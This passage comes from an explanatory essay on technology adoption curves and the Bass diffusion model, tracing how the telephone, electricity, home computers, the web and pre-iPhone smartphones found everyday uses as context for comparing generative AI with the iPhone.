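# Technology adoption curves and the iPhone analogy: how long new platforms take to find everyday uses

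## What adoption curves measure and what the iPhone comparison claims

The iPhone comparison likens generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, to the smartphone. In one version, AI is like the iPhone in its early years, in that people already have the product and everyday uses will come with time. In the other, AI is like smartphones before the iPhone, in that the technology exists but nobody has yet built the product that makes most people want it.

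The two versions give different reasons for waiting. If AI is in its early years, low daily use is normal and should rise over time, but if AI still lacks its iPhone, time alone does little because somebody has to make the missing product first. People who hold the pre-iPhone view speak of an "iPhone moment", when a product arrives that makes an existing technology attractive to most people. They also speak of a missing "killer app", a single use so attractive that people buy a platform to get it. A platform is a technology on which other people build products and services.

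Both camps tend to argue from adoption curves. An adoption curve plots the share of a population that has or uses a technology against time. It is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Having a technology is different from using it, since a person can own a device for years and hardly touch it.

### Why adoption is S-shaped

The best-known explanation of the S-curve comes from the communication scholar Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition, 1983) drew together decades of research on how farmers, doctors and households take up new things. He argued that most people judge an innovation by the experience of people like themselves who already have it, rather than by scientific studies. At first there are few such people to ask, so adoption is slow. Each new adopter then tells others, and adoption speeds up until about half the group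 has adopted. After that, growth slows because adopters find it increasingly hard to meet anyone who has not heard of the innovation. Rogers compared the process to an unchecked epidemic. He placed the take-off between roughly 10 and 25 percent adoption, and thought that beyond this point it was probably impossible to stop an innovation from spreading further.

Plotting new adopters per year, rather than the running total, turns the S-curve into a bell curve. Rogers divided this bell into five groups by distance from the average adoption date. The first 2.5 percent to adopt are "innovators", the next 13.5 percent are "early adopters", the next 34 percent are the "early majority", the next 34 percent are the "late majority", and the last 16 percent are "laggards". These percentages are properties of the normal distribution and are the same for any innovation whose adoption dates follow it,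 though writers on technology often cite them as findings. They are also shares of the people who eventually adopt, and Rogers acknowledged that his scheme leaves out those who never do. A technology that 16 percent of adults use has reached the edge of the early majority only if every adult will eventually adopt it. If only half will, about a third of its eventual users have already adopted it.

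What makes one innovation spread faster than another? Rogers named five attributes, all of them matters of perception:

- Relative advantage: how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces.
- Compatibility: how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs.
- Complexity: how hard it seems to understand and use.
- Trialability: how easily people can try it on a small scale.
- Observability: how visible its results are to others.

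Legal Evolution (2017), a publication on innovation in the legal industry, repeats Rogers's estimate that the five attributes together explain between 49 and 87 percent of the variance in adoption rates. Rogers also noted a review of 75 studies that found the most support for advantage, compatibility and complexity, and less for trialability and observability.

His cases show how much compatibility can matter, especially where an innovation has to become a habit. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, a health worker spent two years urging housewives to boil their drinking water every day. Local custom held that only the sick should drink boiled water, and she persuaded 11 of 200 families. Trialability helped hybrid seed corn spread. Every Iowa farmer in a 1943 study planted it on part of the land before switching to it completely.

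Trialability is also where smartphones and chatbots differ most. A smartphone is a considerable expense, while trying a free chatbot takes a minute. Easy trial should make the count of AI users rise quickly, but it also makes the count a weaker guide to what people do afterwards. Rogers ran into a version of this problem in 1954, when he asked an Iowa farmer whether he used a certain weed spray. The farmer explained in some detail the unusual ways he used it, and Rogers ticked "adopter" on his questionnaire. Diffusion researchers did not begin to study "re-invention", the changes users make to an innovation as they take it up, until the 1970s. The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* reports a related criticism, that Rogers's approach reduces a messy process to a decision for or against.

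*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) describes several mechanisms besides word of mouth that can produce an S-curve. In "probit" models, people differ in what a technology costs them or is worth to them, and each adopts it once it is worth more to them than it costs. If most people are near the middle of the range, a steady fall in price produces an S-curve even without word of mouth. In models of information cascades, people hesitate among several options until a few pioneers settle on one, and then the rest copy them. Communication tools add another mechanism, because they become more useful as more people have them. The Open University course cites M. Lynne Markus's argument that such tools either spread very fast or, without a critical mass, fall out of use altogether. A chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends do not have one, so this mechanism probably matters less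 for AI than it did for the telephone.

Nobody can tell from the S-curve alone which of these mechanisms produced it, and the difference matters for the iPhone comparison. If word of mouth drives adoption, an unchanged product will spread given enough time, which fits the early-years version of the comparison. If people are waiting until the product is worth having, then price, quality or complements must change first, which is closer to the pre-iPhone version. A complement is something else a technology needs before a use becomes practical, such as a flat-rate data plan for watching video on a phone or a network of drivers for hailing a car.

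### The Bass model

Frank Bass turned the word-of-mouth account into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), whose garbled title is a misprint, and tested it on eleven consumer durables. He began with the people who will eventually buy a product. Let F(t) be the share of them who have bought it by time t. Those who have not yet bought do so at the rate p + qF(t). The number p, the "coefficient of innovation", stands for outside influence such as advertising and press coverage, and it acts on people however many others have adopted. The number q, the "coefficient of imitation", stands for the influence of existing adopters, and its effect grows with their share. Starting from no adopters at time zero, the solution is

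F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is larger than p, yearly sales rise to a peak and then fall, and the running total forms an S-shaped curve. When p is larger, sales are highest at launch and decline from there, as with many blockbuster films.

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. The average annual values were 0.03 for p (outside influence) and 0.38 for q (imitation). At these values, adoption starts at 3 percent of eventual adopters a year, and imitation overtakes outside influence shortly before the end of year two, when about 8 percent have adopted. Adoption is fastest just after year 6, at about 11 percent of all eventual adopters a year. Half have adopted by year 6.5 and 81 percent by year 10. The average product in this literature has reached only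 about 23 percent of its eventual adopters after four years, so a slow start is no sign of failure.

That is the best support the model can give to the early-years version, and it depends on several simplifying assumptions. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, lists them. The size of the eventual market is fixed, and customers either adopt or do not. The model covers only first purchases. Everyone can come into contact with everyone else, and adopters always speak favourably of the innovation. Sales do not depend on whether people adopt other innovations. Later researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, but the plain curve that people sketch in arguments about AI keeps them all.

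The note also explains how to forecast sales of a product too new to have a sales record, by using p and q from a similar product that has already spread. The iPhone comparison is an informal use of this method. Lilien and colleagues warn that the method has a "success bias". Most past data come from innovations that succeeded, and researchers know little about the sales patterns of those that failed, so a forecast by analogy will look favourable for almost any new product. The iPhone comparison has this bias because the iPhone is one of the most successful consumer products in history.

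### How little early data reveal about the ceiling

The Bass formula gives a share of eventual adopters. Multiplying that by the ceiling, the level at which adoption will stop, gives a share of the population, but nobody knows the ceiling while a technology is young. The table follows two imaginary technologies. The first will eventually be used by every adult and follows the average curve just described. The second will stop at half of adults and has somewhat higher values of p and q.

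| Share of all adults at the end of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100% (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 4% | 9% | 15% | 23% | 44% | 81% |
| Ceiling 50% (p = 0.058, q = 0.50) | 4% | 9% | 16% | 23% | 37% | 48% |

At the end of each of the first four years, the two adoption rates are within half a percentage point of each other, well inside the sampling error of an ordinary poll. By year 10, nearly all adults use one technology, while adoption of the other has leveled off at just under half.

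Forecasters who fit such curves to real data meet the same difficulty. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Van den Bulte and Lilien examined a pattern that recurs across studies: the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. The estimated strength of imitation also tends to fall as researchers add later years to the data. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar bias in logistic curves, a simpler S-shaped family. With any program, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. The review therefore advises forecasters to favour the result with the highest ceiling. It also cites a study of 35,000 fits to simulated data, which produced tables showing how uncertain the ceiling is, depending on how much of the curve the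 data cover and how large their errors are. Some researchers, it reports, trust no estimate made before the curve's midpoint.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on the misuse of S-curves, includes a more lenient rule of thumb that prediction becomes reliable once adoption has passed a third of the ceiling. The paper adds that such a rule may be trustworthy only when the ceiling is known from independent evidence, because otherwise one cannot tell whether adoption has passed a third of it. In the table, 23 percent in year 4 is nearly half of one ceiling and less than a quarter of the other. The size of the population limits how many people can use AI, but it is no reason to think that everyone will.

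### When the technology itself keeps changing

The Bass model assumes that each innovation spreads independently of others, which is least plausible for what economists call a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the criteria for one in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them, the technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make it easier to invent and produce new products and processes. Electricity and information technology are the usual examples. Robert Gordon argued that information technology does not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the electricity and information technology eras are similar.

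What people adopt as a general-purpose technology in year ten may differ greatly from what they adopted in year one, because other inventors have built on it. An adoption curve counts both as the same technology. Calling a technology general-purpose also doesn't settle whether the iPhone comparison fits it. Even if a technology meets all three criteria in the long run, most people may have little daily use for it for many years, and that period could end through gradual improvement or through one well-made product.

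### Spread and intensity of use

Adoption curves also leave out how much each adopter uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri give the example of payment cards, whose diffusion can be measured by the share of people who have a card or by the number of card transactions per person. The second figure is the first multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder, so it can keep rising long after everyone who wants a card has one. Traditional counts of firms have the same problem, because a company counts as an adopter whether one worker uses a technology or all of them do. By one estimate that Comin and Mestieri cite, differences in how intensively mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity gap between countries' cotton mills around 1910.

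When a measure includes how intensively people use a technology, the adoption curve is often not S-shaped. Comin and Mestieri report a test in which Comin and other colleagues fitted logistic curves to data on 115 technologies in many countries, mostly using measures such as electricity output or cars per head. After they excluded obsolete technologies and series with too little curvature to judge, 3,921 combinations of technology and country remained. The logistic curve fitted 53 percent of them badly, most commonly because people kept finding more uses for the technology or acquiring more of it, so use never levelled off where the model required.

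Spread and intensity can even move in opposite directions. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. New technologies took an average of 42 years after their invention to arrive in a country, and over time poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they arrived. But the gap widened in how intensively countries used the technologies once they had them, with non-Western countries using them on average about half as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri estimate that this widening gap accounts for the divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries during the twentieth century. Their measure of intensity is coarse for present purposes, since telephone lines relative to the size of an economy can rise when more households have a telephone as well as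 when each household has more of them. For AI, the findings still show that figures on who has access to a technology can converge while its actual use does not.

### Three clocks

For a consumer technology it helps to divide the matter further and keep three clocks, each of which can run fast or slow.

*Reach* is the share of people who own a technology or use it at all. Most adoption charts show reach, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

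*Daily share* is the share of all adults who use the technology on a typical day. Companies rarely publish this figure. They more often report daily or weekly active users, and analysts divide daily users by weekly users to get the DAU/WAU ratio, a rough measure of habit. The ratio ranges from about 14 percent, if each weekly user uses the product on only one day, to 100 percent, if they all use it every day.

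*Settled uses* are those that most owners return to regularly, though not necessarily every day. Checking a map can be a settled use even if people do it only twice a month. A universal everyday use is something most adults, across ages and occupations, do on most days. Very few uses of any technology meet this stricter standard, and people who ask when AI will become part of everyday life do not always say which standard they mean.

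The clocks can give different readings, as an invented example shows. A shop in a town with 1,000 adults begins to sell a new pocket device.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners (reach) | 100 (10%) | 600 (60%) | 650 (65%) |
| Users in a typical week | 80 | 400 | 600 |
| Users on a typical day (daily share) | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) | 450 (45%) |
| DAU/WAU ratio | 75% | 30% | 75% |
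| Settled uses | none | none | messages, directions |

In year 1 the owners are enthusiasts, and most of them use the device daily, each for something different. By year 3 it has become cheap and fashionable, and most of the town has one, though most owners rarely use it. Between years 3 and 6 hardly anyone new buys it, yet daily use almost quadruples because the town gets a wireless network and a good messaging service. By year 6, 420 owners send messages with it on most days and 400 use it for directions a few times a month. Both are settled uses, since more than half of the 650 owners return to them, but neither is a universal everyday use, since even messaging reaches only 42 percent of the town's adults on most days.

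Someone who looked only at reach would have concluded in year 3 that adoption was complete, before most of the change in daily life had happened. The DAU/WAU ratio is also misleading, because it leaves out everyone who does not use the device at all. It is the same in years 1 and 6, although the daily share grew more than sevenfold. The ratio fell between those years partly because casual owners joined the enthusiasts, so it can fall even while daily use grows.

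In year 3, evidence from the town would have supported both versions of the iPhone comparison. Reach was high, but daily use was low and people had not settled on a use for the device. Someone who thought the technology was in its early years would have predicted that habits would follow ownership, while someone who thought its iPhone was still missing would have predicted that they wouldn't until somebody built something better. Habits did form on the same device, but only after the network and the messaging service arrived, so both could have claimed to be at least half right.

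## 1876 to 2000: how the telephone, electricity, the home computer and the web found everyday uses

People have also owned real platforms for years before settling on a use for them. How long this took, and what brought it about, varied a good deal between the telephone, electricity, the home computer and the web.

### The telephone and the phonograph

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) used the industry's advertising to trace how it expected people to use the telephone, in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, the French version of his article "The Telephone Industry Discovers Sociability". Because the telephone descended from the telegraph, promoters expected people to use it in the same way, for short practical messages. Advertisements recommended it for passing on news, ordering groceries and sending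 urgent messages, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology. Companies complained about frivolous calls and told customers to be businesslike.

Customers chatted on the telephone anyway. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the manager of one telephone company surveyed the calls on his lines in 1909 and disapprovingly classed 30 percent of them as "idle gossip", with an average length of 7.5 minutes. Besides habits carried over from the telegraph, companies had a financial reason to object. Many local customers paid a flat rate, so a long chat tied up a line without bringing in extra money.

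The industry eventually changed its mind, though accounts differ on when. According to Smithsonian Magazine, companies were promoting the telephone as a cure for isolation within a few years of the 1909 survey, while The Engines of Our Ingenuity dates the change to the 1920s. Women were especially keen users. The industry first discouraged their calls vigorously and later promoted them wholeheartedly, according to Blackwell's synopsis of *America Calling*, Fischer's book on three Californian communities.

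The gap lasted 35 to 50 years if we measure it to when the companies began to market the telephone for conversation. Customers were using it that way within 33 years at most, and probably much sooner, because managers didn't survey idle gossip until it was common enough to bother them. Fischer credits the change entirely to consumers. His history is good evidence for the early-years version of the iPhone comparison, because people found the telephone's main domestic use without waiting for a new product. It also suggests that a company's account of its product's purpose can be a poor guide to how people use it.

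About 42 percent of American households had a telephone in 1929, well past the point where Rogers thought an innovation's spread probably became unstoppable. The share fell to 32 percent during the Depression and did not recover until about 1942.

Thomas Edison similarly misjudged the phonograph, which he invented in 1877. In *The Phonograph and its Future*, an 1878 article for the *North American Review*, he wrote of its "almost universal applicability". His list of uses, reproduced in History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph*, began with letter writing and dictation, followed by talking books for blind people, the teaching of elocution and, in fourth place, the reproduction of music. An announcement from the same year, reprinted in American Heritage (1986), also names dictation as the machine's main use. Coin-operated phonographs began playing music in saloons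 in 1889, and music became the phonograph's main business. Edison had thought of music within a year of the invention but ranked it too low. Talking books also found a large audience, about a century later.

### Electricity in homes and factories

People who cite electricity as a precedent for AI often conflate two separate histories. In homes, people used electricity for light, as its makers expected. Families with electric light used it every evening from the first day, so daily use followed ownership almost exactly. Bringing the wires to houses took decades. Only about 3 percent of American residences had electric lighting at the turn of the century, two decades after Edison's lamp of 1879. Appliances came later still. The electric iron was common by the 1920s, but the refrigerator didn't reach half of homes until the 1940s.

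The wait in factories had a different cause, which the economic historian Paul David described in "The Dynamo and the Computer", a short 1990 paper. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article written after David's death, repeats his figure that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories in 1900.

David's explanation is the shape of the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network's summary of the argument, owners stacked their factories on many floors around the engine, and every belt ran at the same speed. Owners placed machines according to their need for power, regardless of the order of the work.

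Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and later still each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930. He found that electricity saved energy but, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same labour and capital. Owners got that second gain only by rearranging the factory. With a motor on every machine, they could put the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But few owners would tear down a working steam plant to do this, so much of the change waited until old plants wore out or new ones were built. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an anonymous interactive summary of David's paper, puts the productivity gain in the 1920s, forty years after the first power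 stations.

David wrote the paper to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) cites estimates of total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not account for. In the United States it was about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, and 0.04 percent from 1966 to 1989. David thought computers were at the stage the dynamo had reached in 1900. He argued that a general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulation and "habits of mind" before it raises productivity, and that putting these in place typically takes decades.

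Other economists disagreed, some because they thought the statistics were missing real gains and others because they thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel argued that computers were too small a part of the capital stock for their growth to matter much to the whole economy. David accepted that this might be true but replied that it did not explain why productivity growth had collapsed. He also cautioned that his own analogy did not guarantee a good outcome, because firms can spend years on approaches that fail. He used the term "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, for the habit of seeing a bright future clearly but the obstacles just ahead only dimly.

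David's forty years are how long businesses took to reorganise around a technology and produce more with it. They are a reasonable precedent for when AI will raise output in offices, but a weak one for how long individuals take to form a daily habit, because a household could use electric light without rebuilding the house.

### The home computer

Ready-made personal computers went on sale in 1977. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out for one of them, the Apple II, in 1979. When a user changed one number in its grid, VisiCalc recalculated every figure that depended on it. People who did budgets for a living had been redoing such sums by hand, and some bought an Apple II just to run VisiCalc. It is the standard example of a killer app, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly is among those who now use it as a benchmark for AI.

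VisiCalc was a reason to have a computer at the office. For the home, manufacturers suggested household accounts, recipe files and children's lessons, but sceptics answered that a chequebook and a box of cards already did most of this. There was some support for the sceptics' view in the market, where Texas Instruments left the home computer business in 1983 and IBM gave up on the PCjr, its home model, in 1985.

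*Computer Use in the United States* (Kominski, 1988) reports answers to the Census Bureau's first questions about computers, asked in October 1984. Only 8.2 percent of households had a computer, and about 70 percent of those had bought it that year or the year before. Of the adults who had one at home, 53 percent used it. The most common use, reported by 59 percent of these users, was learning to use the computer. Video games came next at 45 percent, followed by household records at 40 percent, work at 37 percent and word processing at 33 percent.

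The median adult user of a home computer turned it on 2.6 days a week. Since about 5 percent of all adults used a home computer, perhaps 2 percent did so on a typical day. At work, 24 million people, a quarter of employed adults, used a computer, about three times as many as at home.

Later surveys show how this changed. Tech Monitor reported what people told the Census Bureau about their computer use in 1989, and *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999) extended the series to 1997.

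| | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a computer | 8% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| Adults with a computer at home who used it | 53% | 58% | 66% | 71% |
| Adult users who did word processing | 33% | 62% | – | 71% |
| Adult users who played games | 45% | 44% | – | 54% |

Even as computers spread to less enthusiastic households, the share of adults who used the computer in their home rose in every survey. Word processing overtook games some time between 1984 and 1989. But by 1997 only about half of the adults who lived with a computer used it for word processing (71 percent of the 71 percent who used one), and the survey did not record how often. On a strict reading, the home computer took twelve to twenty years to get its first settled use, which was word processing, an improvement on the typewriter.

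The Times Mirror Center, a forerunner of the Pew Research Center, estimated in *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995) that 24 million Americans used a home computer on a typical day, or about one adult in eight. Its poll found that 36 percent of households had a computer and 9 percent had once owned one but no longer did, which is one former owner for every four households with a computer. Ownership curves don't show these former owners, because new buyers replace them in the total.

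### The web

The internet began in 1969 as the Arpanet, a network that let researchers share one another's computers. E-mail came two years later as an extra. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 to help physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep track of their documents. In 1993 a graphical browser called Mosaic made the web easy for the general public to use.

At first, people mostly used the web to look around. In the Times Mirror centre's mid-1995 poll, only 3 percent of Americans had ever been on the web, and the most popular way to find a new site was "surfing". More people were online in some form, mainly through subscription services such as America Online, but few of them depended on it. Of these users, 20 percent went online every day, 32 percent said they would miss it a lot, and 8 percent had bought something online in the previous month. More than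 8 million households had a computer with a modem, which connected it to a telephone line, but never used the modem.

E-mail was the exception. Fifty-three percent of online users sent or received it at least once a week, compared with 30 percent who got news that often. Half of e-mail users checked their messages every day. By the definition used here, e-mail was already a settled use among online users while the web was still a novelty.

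The 1995 poll shows that early users' attachment to a technology can be a misleading guide to its future. Forty percent of people who used CD-ROM drives, which played encyclopedias and games from a disc, said they would miss them a lot, a higher share than for online services. A careful analyst with the best survey data of 1995 could reasonably have bet on the CD-ROM over online services.

Between June 1995 and October 1996, the share of online users who had tried the web rose from 21 to 73 percent, and the share who had used it in the past week rose from 12 to 51 percent, according to the Pew Research Center. Newburger reports that in 1997, 81 percent of home internet users looked up information, the same share that used e-mail, while 15 percent shopped.

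The best record of everyday use comes from March 2000, when the Pew Internet & American Life Project (2000) began asking people what they had ever done online and what they had done "yesterday". The last column below converts their answers to shares of all adults, about 48 percent of whom had internet access.

| | Internet users who had ever done it | Internet users who did it on a typical day | All adults who did it on a typical day |
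|---|---|---|---|
| Go online at all | – | 60% | 29% |
| Send e-mail | 91% | 52% | 25% |
| Get news | 60% | 22% | 11% |
| Surf for fun | 63% | 21% | 10% |
| Research a product | 74% | 14% | 7% |
| Bank online | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| Buy a product | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Nearly as many people had ever researched a product online as had used e-mail, but on a typical day e-mail was almost four times as common. Almost three times as many people had bought something online as had banked there, yet slightly more people banked on a given day, because those who started banking online kept doing it. Some of the difference is natural, since nobody needs to buy a plane ticket every day. Even so, "have you ever" questions greatly overstate how far a technology has entered daily life, and early surveys of a new platform usually rely on them.

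The Pew project argued that e-mail was no longer the internet's only killer app, because as many people did something on the web each day (48 million) as used e-mail. But those 48 million people were spread across about two dozen activities, none of which drew more than 22 percent of users. People came to use the web every day for many small purposes, several of them occasional, while e-mail was still the only use that most users returned to daily. Even so, three quarters of adults did not send an e-mail on a typical day.

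Between 1995 and 2000, daily internet use probably grew much faster than overall use, even allowing for a change in the survey question. The share of adults who were online rose from roughly 14 percent to about 48 percent, while the share online on a given day rose from something like 3 percent to 29 percent. The 1995 survey counted people who went online every day and the 2000 survey counted those who had gone online the day before, which exaggerates the growth in daily use. Over the same period, the share of users who would miss the internet a lot rose only from 32 to 43 percent.

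The web, which came from outside the computer industry, also changed what a home computer was for and gave households a much better reason to buy one in 1999 than they had in 1985. Newburger (2001), in *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States*, found that 51 percent of households had a computer in August 2000 and 41.5 percent had internet access. Fewer than half of the homes with a computer had someone online in 1997, but more than four in five did by 2000. Computer ownership grew by about 5 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2000, compared with about 1.4 points a year between 1984 and 1989. The web does not explain all of this acceleration, because computers were also getting cheaper and adoption normally speeds up as it approaches the middle of an S-curve.

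### How long each platform took

The table shows how long each platform took to reach half of American households. The years for the home computer and the internet come from Newburger's figures, extended by one year for the internet. The years for the telephone and electricity are approximate and come from the Census Bureau's historical statistics.

| | Half of US households | Years from an early launch date | Years from a later launch date | Years from 10% to 50% | First ordinary use |
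|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | about 1946 | 70 (Bell's patent, 1876) | 52 (end of Bell's patents, 1894) | about 43 | Social calls, by 1909 |
| Electricity | about 1925 | 46 (Edison's lamp, 1879) | 43 (New York power station, 1882) | about 17 | Lighting, at once |
| Home computer | 2000 | 25 (Altair kit, 1975) | 19 (IBM PC, 1981) | about 14 | Word processing, 1989 to 1997 |
| Internet at home | about 2001 | 32 (Arpanet, 1969) | 8 (Mosaic browser, 1993) | about 5 | E-mail, by 1995 |

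Choosing a later launch year barely changes the measured adoption time for electricity, but it cuts the time by a quarter for the telephone and the home computer and by three quarters for the internet. With the early dates, the internet spread more slowly than the home computer. With the later ones, it spread more than twice as fast. None of these dates is wrong, but they measure different things. The internet did begin with the Arpanet in 1969, but no household could have joined it then, so counting from that year combines the time engineers spent building the network with the time the public spent adopting it. The same choice arises with AI, which can be dated from the first neural networks or from ChatGPT.

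Measuring how long a product takes to go from 10 percent of households to 50 percent avoids the argument about when it launched. But it leaves out the early years, when few people want the product and nobody is sure what it is for, and the iPhone comparison is about those years.

### Whether each platform spreads faster than the last

Writers often say that adoption keeps accelerating. According to Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019), the car took 74 years to go from about 10 to 90 percent of American households, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and colour television 19. The data come from Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), which combines more than a dozen sources, from economic histories to market research. GlobeChart's *Adoption Curves of Major Technologies*, an anonymous page, makes a stronger claim, that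 each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before. By its count, the telephone took 71 years to reach half of households, electricity 30, television 26 and the internet 15.

Several of these numbers depend on when the count starts and ends. P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time* gives 99 years for the telephone, compared with Tech Brew's 66, because it counts up to the peak of 95 percent in 2002. GlobeChart's 26 years for television must start with the experimental broadcasts of the late 1920s, since television reached half of homes in about 1954, about eight years after sets went on general sale at the end of the Second World War. GlobeChart's 30 years for electricity looks like a mistake. It counts from 1882, which would put the halfway point in 1912, but the Census Bureau's historical statistics show that only about 16 percent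 of homes had electric service that year.

Measured between consistent endpoints, adoption did not speed up steadily from one technology to the next. Colour television took 19 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. The mobile phone, which came later, took 25 years to go from 10 to 96 percent by the P2P Foundation's count. The same list gives 24 years for the computer, but starts at 20 percent. Computers were in 10 percent of households in about 1986, according to the Census series, and in 89 percent in 2016, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, so a comparable figure is about 30 years. The home computer spread more slowly than colour television, and the first half of its spread took more than twice as long as black-and-white television's.

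The telephone and electricity were introduced within three years of each other, and each had reached about 35 percent of American homes by 1920. By 1930, electricity was in 68 percent of homes and the telephone in 41 percent. Households paid a monthly bill for a telephone when they could often use one at a neighbour's house or a shop. Electric light was useful every night, and by the 1920s the same wires could also power an iron or a radio. How much households wanted each service and what it cost to keep seem to have mattered more than when it was introduced.

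The evidence for acceleration is better across countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, and they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years, with a similar decline for newer technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. These results are averages over many technologies, so they are compatible with slow exceptions such as the home computer.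 They also measure how soon a technology reaches a country and how quickly countries catch up with one another, not how fast a technology spreads among the households of one rich country.

Recent platforms have spread quickly partly because they built on earlier ones. The web could spread through American homes in under a decade because most of them already had a telephone line and a growing number had a computer. A family that went online in 1998 was adding the last and cheapest part to a system that had taken more than a century to build. A chatbot builds on even more existing technology because it runs on phones and computers people already own. This is one reason to be careful with surveys that compare the early spread of AI with that of the PC and the internet.

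A technology can also spread faster without becoming part of daily life sooner. When half of American homes had electricity, the people in those homes used it every day. In 2000, about half of American adults had internet access, but 29 percent of adults went online on a typical day, and e-mail accounted for most of that daily use.

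## 1994 to 2007: smartphones before the iPhone

While the web was spreading through American homes, manufacturers were already selling phones that could do some of the things a computer did. IBM's Simon went on sale in August 1994 through the American carrier BellSouth. It had a touchscreen, a calendar, an address book and e-mail, and it could send faxes. It weighed half a kilogram, and its modem would have needed nearly three minutes to receive a small photograph. BellSouth sold about 50,000 and withdrew the phone in February 1995.

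Most of the parts of a modern smartphone came on the market over the next twelve years, but smartphones still made up fewer than one in ten of the phones sold worldwide in 2006.

### Pocket computers for work

Nokia's 9000 Communicator (1996) opened like a miniature laptop and weighed almost 400 grams. Palm's Pilot, an electronic organiser from the same year, fitted in a shirt pocket and sold much better. But it was not a phone, and owners updated it by placing it in a cradle connected to their computer. In 2002 Handspring, set up by Palm's founders, combined Palm's software with a phone in the Treo. These devices appealed mainly to people with busy work schedules.

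BlackBerry came closest to an everyday use. The Canadian company Research In Motion launched it in 1999 as a pager with a small keyboard. E-mail arrived on it automatically, so owners didn't have to dial in to check for it. Some checked their BlackBerrys so compulsively that the editors of Webster's New World dictionary chose "Crackberry" as their word of the year for 2006. Yet BlackBerry had only about 8 million subscribers in early 2007, roughly 0.3 percent of the world's mobile subscriptions. Employers paid for many BlackBerry subscriptions, because the service worked best when a company connected it to its own mail server, and few people outside work received e-mail that couldn't wait until they got home.

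### WAP in Europe

European carriers tried to reach everyone else with the Wireless Application Protocol, or WAP, a standard for showing short pages of text on an ordinary phone. Ramsay and Nielsen (2000), in *WAP Usability*, gave 20 people in London a WAP phone for a week. At the end, 70 percent said they were unlikely to use one within a year. Checking the local weather took 2.7 minutes on average at the start of the week and still took 1.9 minutes at the end. Carriers charged by the minute, and one woman calculated that it would be cheaper to buy a newspaper and throw away everything but the television listings. The biggest problem was failed connections, which users also had to pay for.

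The sample was small, but Ramsay and Nielsen had chosen people who were already interested in WAP, which makes the participants' rejection of it more telling. Only 20 percent ruled out using it within three years, though. The researchers' main objection to the handsets was that they were designed as telephones. They hoped that a device the size of a deck of cards, with a screen covering its whole surface, would go on sale in 2001.

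Many people who owned a WAP phone did not use it to go online. In a 2001 J.D. Power survey, which Out-Law News covered, 68 percent of British households had a mobile phone. Nearly one in ten of those households had a WAP phone, but people used only a third of the WAP phones to go online, so about 2 percent of all households went online this way. Among people without a WAP phone, the share interested in going online by mobile had fallen from one in three to one in four within a year. J.D. Power attributed the fall partly to bad publicity, which the Bass model does not account for.

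### i-mode in Japan

NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest mobile carrier, launched a similar service called i-mode in February 1999. i-mode had 1 million subscribers by August of that year, 5 million by March 2000 and 10 million about five months later, according to DoCoMo figures published in Computerworld. In *i-Mode*, a Stanford business school case, Whang (2002) puts the total at 18 million within two years, or 45 percent of DoCoMo's voice customers. The phones had small screens, and the network carried about 10 kilobits per second, no faster than the networks on which WAP was failing in Europe.

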